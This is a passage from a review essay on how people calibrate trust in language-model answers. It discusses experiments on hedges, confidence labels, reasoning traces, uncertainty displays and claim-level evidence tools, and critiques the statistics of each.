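*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. The models, all from before 2025, answered multiple-choice and short-answer questions and gave explanations in their usual style. People overestimated how accurate the answers were, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

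The researchers then changed the explanations so that their wording matched the model's internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed, as people's confidence came closer to the model's and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So at least part of the problem was that the usual wording left out information the model already had, although better wording can convey only what the internal confidence contains.

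The wording of an uncertainty cue also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", people were less confident in the system and agreed with it less, and their own answers were more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy improved because fewer people followed wrong answers, although many still did. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

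The benefit of a hedge depends on whether it appears with the wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* tested this with 210 participants. They read recorded exchanges in which a person who couldn't see the board told an AI system which puzzle piece to place, and they decided whether to accept each of the system's moves. The researchers kept the moves the same and varied what participants saw.

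| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's original message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| Message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| Description, with hedges chosen by the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
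| The original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all, partly because the system often just repeated the instruction. The hedges in the third row helped a great deal, but the researchers had used the right answers to place them only on wrong moves, which no real system could do. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, people rejected more moves of both kinds and were worse at telling them apart than with the description alone.

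Self-generated hedges did badly in that result for a reason particular to this experiment. On the moves that people judged, the model's uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right from wrong, though it did somewhat better over the full set of recorded moves. People therefore relied on an uninformative cue. The experiment shows how much harm a bad hedge can do, but hedges from a model whose uncertainty better predicts its errors might do less harm, or some good.

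The largest experiment on such cues also used uninformative ones. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users a picture of one conversation with a chatbot. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answers told people to water a snake plant every day, multiplied a force by a mass to get an acceleration, or gave a starting dose for a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. Below the answer, people saw a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing.

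People rated the accuracy of the chatbot's right answers at an average of 3.78 on a five-point scale, and its wrong answers at 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence label, ratings averaged 3.77 when the label was high and 3.62 when it was low. The researchers assigned the labels without regard to whether the answer was right, yet the labels affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Their effect was much the same for right and wrong answers, so they didn't help people tell the two apart. These differences are all small, and people rated the chatbot without deciding whether to act on its advice.

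Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed eight users about what an AI system's confidence meant to them. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence as a sign that the system had already checked the answer ("you double-checked, you verified"). Several users switched between these readings within one interview. A user who thinks 85% means "already checked" has no reason to check the answer, which defeats the figure's purpose.

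### What people gain from reading the reasoning

Reasoning could help users find mistakes themselves, which a hedge can't do, but the results so far are mixed. The earlier finding that explanations increase reliance on language models comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In a controlled experiment with 308 participants and general-knowledge questions, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

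Palod and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation with people who had little chance of solving the problems themselves. High-school graduates judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. They had studied these subjects, but not to that level. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

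Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only R1's answer. Each of the other four also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards, so they were not based on how R1 had reached its answer.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Judgements correct |
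|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 58.3% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 60.4% |

In the paper's results, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. They told right from wrong exactly as accurately as people who saw arguments on both sides. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, and by less than 4 points, while it raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14. These results don't support the abstract's claim that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments on both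 sides help people tell the difference.

The paper also says that traces and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47%, compared with 41% to 44% in the groups that saw an explanation.

People shown arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, which matters if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. But the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% seems to correspond to 45 wrong answers accepted instead of 52, out of 96 in each group. With samples of this size, a difference of up to 14 points could easily be due to chance, and the main results include no significance tests. The only difference from the answer-only group that is clearly larger than 14 points is the increase in right answers accepted with the trace, and even that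 is borderline.

People's opinion of a reasoning trace strongly influenced whether they accepted the answer. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and 36% when they didn't. The published percentages imply that about 45% of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with 56% of the others. Finding a trace unhelpful was therefore weak evidence of an error, and people relied on it too heavily.

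The participants couldn't solve the problems, so they could judge a trace only by how it read. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested 50 people on easier material where they could follow each step, such as school arithmetic, logic puzzles and questions about a supplied text. GPT-5 produced the reasoning in six formats. The researchers planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the traces and asked people to find the faulty step or say there was none.

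| Format | Found the faulty step | Saw an error in a correct trace | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with little or no visible reasoning | 60% | 13% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 96% | 8% | 22% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 73% | 13% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57% | 19% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 91% | 21% | 22% |
| A general template, then its application | 52% | 17% | 14% |

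People found errors most reliably in plain steps, but slightly more of them preferred the format that began with a plan, in which they missed over 40% of the errors. Preference is a poor guide to what helps users, as was self-rated understanding in Papantonis and Belle's study. The gap in false alarms, between 8% and 21%, is less informative than it looks because each person judged at most one trace per format in this part of the study, so the gap amounts to at most about seven judgements.

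This experiment doesn't show that users will find 96% of the errors in step-by-step reasoning, because its participants knew that some traces contained an error, and the researchers had confined each error to one identifiable step. When a language model makes an error by itself, every step may seem plausible, or the false premise may be a fact that the user can't check from the text. Together with the exam-problem study, the experiment suggests that reasoning is most useful to people who can verify its steps.

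### Uncertainty for the whole answer, for each step or for each word

With a long answer, designers also have to choose how finely to divide the uncertainty. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail with 192 people, 48 in each group. Everyone answered the same eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, with the same answers from the language model GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. They could also open the links in each answer or search the web in a panel beside it. The groups saw different displays of uncertainty:

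- The *baseline group* saw none.
- The *whole-answer group* saw a bar with one percentage, which the model had produced when asked how uncertain it was.
- The *step group* saw a diagram with the main claim in the middle and the points for and against it around the outside, each with its own percentage.
- The *word group* saw the text with the less certain words shaded in red.

The shading was based on the probability with which the model had generated each word. If the model gave a word a probability of 70%, the word's uncertainty was 30%. This differs from doubt about a fact. A model that is equally likely to write "usually" or "often" will have an uncertainty of about 50% for whichever it chooses, even though the two words mean nearly the same thing. It can also give a very high probability to a wrong date.

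| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 61.7% |
| Steps | 82% | 52% | 64.6% |
| Words | 89% | 57% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading the words significantly raised agreement with the model, from 67% to 73%, and the rise was about 6 points whether the answer was right or wrong. One possible reason is that the lack of shading on most of the text reassured people. Some participants said the shading showed them what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

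Other research on word-level cues has had mixed results. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tools for reading research, cites an experiment in which such cues reduced overreliance but often slowed users down without making their reliance more appropriate. In *Generation probabilities are not enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2025) gave programmers code suggestions from an AI system. Highlighting the parts with a low generation probability was no better than highlighting nothing. Programmers worked faster when the highlights marked the parts that a separate model predicted they would most likely need to edit. So the level of detail may matter less than whether the cue predicts something the user cares about.

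The step diagram bears most directly on the 2020 proposal, because it shows reasoning and uncertainty together. A user could see why the model gave its answer and which of those reasons was uncertain. The answers in every group included the model's reasoning, so the baseline group had an explanation without uncertainty, and the step group had an explanation with uncertainty attached to each part. If adding uncertainty to reasoning helps people catch errors, the step group should have agreed with fewer wrong answers than the baseline group, but both groups agreed with 52% of them.

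People in the step group checked outside sources less often. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the baseline group, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They also named the AI more often as a basis for their answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside checking, and warn designers about this.

The warning is reasonable, but the reduced checking did no measurable harm. The step group was only about a point less accurate than the baseline group. It also seems to have cut mainly searches that people didn't need. When the model was right, people searched on about 15% of questions in the step group and 27% in the baseline group. When it was wrong, the shares were nearly equal, at 32% and 33%. The diagram may have helped people decide when to search, but this reading is tentative. The step group opened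 far fewer links whether the model was right or wrong, and some of the paper's figures for clicks differ between its text and its table.

The experiment tests the combination as developers could build it today, but it is a fairly weak test of the idea behind the proposal. The percentages were the model's own estimates, which the researchers describe as often overconfident and deliberately didn't calibrate. Tomsett and colleagues wanted uncertainty estimates to separate missing knowledge from ambiguity, and these percentages don't. The diagram also rearranged the reasoning and added points against the answer, so the percentages weren't the only difference between the step group and the baseline. A group with the same diagram but no percentages would have shown what the uncertainty contributed.

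### The view that checkable evidence matters most

Hedges, traces and percentages all describe the model or its reasoning. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. On this view, a passage from a reliable source would be useful even if the model had never used it, while a faithful account of everything the model did would be of little use to someone who couldn't check the result.

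Several of the results above are consistent with the idea that explanations help when users can check them. In the puzzle study, describing the chosen piece let people compare it with the instruction, and they accepted 57% of wrong moves instead of 78%, without accepting fewer right ones. People found planted errors in steps that they could follow. In the 2025 experiment with general-knowledge questions, people relied less on wrong answers when they had sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Users can notice a contradiction without outside knowledge.

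The medical questions offer some support too. Someone who agreed with every answer would have scored 50%, while the baseline group, which had links and a search panel but no uncertainty display, scored 66%. People who judged exam answers without any help scored 54%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and some of the medical participants may have known the answers already. Checking also seems to have had limits, because one participant who reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results got only half of the questions right.

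People also say they prefer evidence. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American users of AI chatbots, the most common ways of checking an answer included searching online and reviewing the sources it gave. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common. Their experiment didn't test whether sources helped users check answers, because participants saw only a picture with source icons and couldn't open anything. The icons slightly improved first impressions of the chatbot. Like a confidence label, a source that users can't read makes an answer look better without helping them check it.

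Readable evidence helps only if people use it. *PaperTrail* describes a tool that breaks a language model's answer into separate claims and links each to matching claims and evidence in research papers. The tool also marks claims without support and relevant points that the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA edited two 300-word drafts by a language model about missions to Mars, one with the tool and the other with an ordinary display that showed the source passage when they clicked on a sentence.

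| | Ordinary sources | Claim-by-claim evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft's wording kept (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell significantly with the claim-by-claim display, but people did not change any more of the text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this gap between trust and behaviour to the time limit of about 20 minutes, a crowded screen and slow software. One participant wrote that the short time had made them depend on the AI more.

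Their measure leaves room for another explanation because it counts how many words people changed, not whether the changes corrected anything. An expert who verified every claim and found the draft sound would get the same score as one who submitted it unread, and an expert who corrected one crucial number would get almost the same score. Nobody recorded how many errors the drafts contained or how many of those errors people fixed. Both displays also let people read the sources, so the study compares two forms of evidence rather than evidence with no evidence. The evidence itself was also flawed. In a test against two existing collections of scientific claims, the tool's claims matched 62% of the reference claims in one collection and 88% in the other.

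### Deciding which claims to check

The case for checkable evidence is strongest when an answer makes one claim. In a long answer, users also need to know where to look. If a user has time to check $n$ claims, a share $p$ of those claims are wrong, and the user recognises each error they check with probability $d$, they will catch $n\times p\times d$ errors on average. Good evidence raises $d$, and perhaps $n$ if it makes checking quicker. A good uncertainty cue raises $p$ by directing users to claims that are more likely to be wrong.

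Suppose an answer contains 40 claims, four of them wrong, and the user can check five.

| | Ordinary links ($d$ = 60%) | Relevant passage beside each claim ($d$ = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| User picks claims at random ($p$ = 10%) | 0.3 errors caught | 0.45 |
| Cue picks claims, half of them wrong ($p$ = 50%) | 1.5 | 2.25 |

In this invented case, the cue makes far more difference than the evidence because the user's choice of which claims to check has much more room to improve than the checking itself. If the answer contained only one claim, the user would have nothing to choose between, and evidence would matter more. A cue is also useless without some means of checking, since $d$ would be no better than a guess.

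In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for this kind of selection. The tool uses signals from the language model's text generation to estimate which details of a long answer lack support, and ranks them. For each detail, it explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it, for example by searching for a date or asking the model to clarify a vague phrase. It also looks for inconsistent statements within the answer. The comparison display used the same estimates but only labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support.

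Eighteen people each used two displays, sentence labels and U-Lens, on answers about people, events or scientific topics. They had to prepare the text for a teammate and could check only five items with Wikipedia or a language model. Setting an item aside or relying on what they already knew didn't count toward that limit. On average, they used 1.75 of the five checks on items without errors with the sentence labels, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. With U-Lens they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and wrote better notes for the teammate about what remained uncertain.

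In the formula, $p$ rose from 65% to 97%. People's accuracy in judging the checked items also rose, from 62.5% to 72.5%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Nearly everything people checked with U-Lens was wrong, so someone who marked all five items as errors would have been right about 97% of the time, a comparison Mei and colleagues don't discuss. Even with the cue and a reference work, participants failed to identify more than a quarter of the errors they checked. They may have recorded some of those as impossible to verify, which is often reasonable.

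The tool is unlikely to be this precise in ordinary use. The researchers left out answers that were nearly flawless or full of mistakes, and an answer with a single error can't supply five worthwhile checks. They also used the same language model, GPT-5.4, to help label the ranking's training data and to help list the errors they scored it against, which may have inflated the results.

Both displays in this experiment gave people information about the model and the same ways of checking, but people used the checks much better when the information was more specific. This is a reason not to dismiss uncertainty cues in favour of evidence, at least for long answers. It also helps to explain why the step diagram did so little to improve accuracy in the medical experiment. The diagram gave people percentages that they could take as a verdict on a single yes-or-no answer, while U-Lens showed them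 which detail to check and how to look it up.

Well-aimed cues can lead people to stop checking unmarked text. Six of the 18 participants worried that the tool had fragmented their reading or might make them overlook unmarked text. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". The study counted checks wasted on sound claims, but not errors that stayed in the text because they were unmarked. Those would include the model's confident errors, which no uncertainty display has caught so far. A tool could direct one of the five checks to an unmarked claim chosen at random, which would be a small burden on the user and would gradually reveal how many errors the marks were missing.
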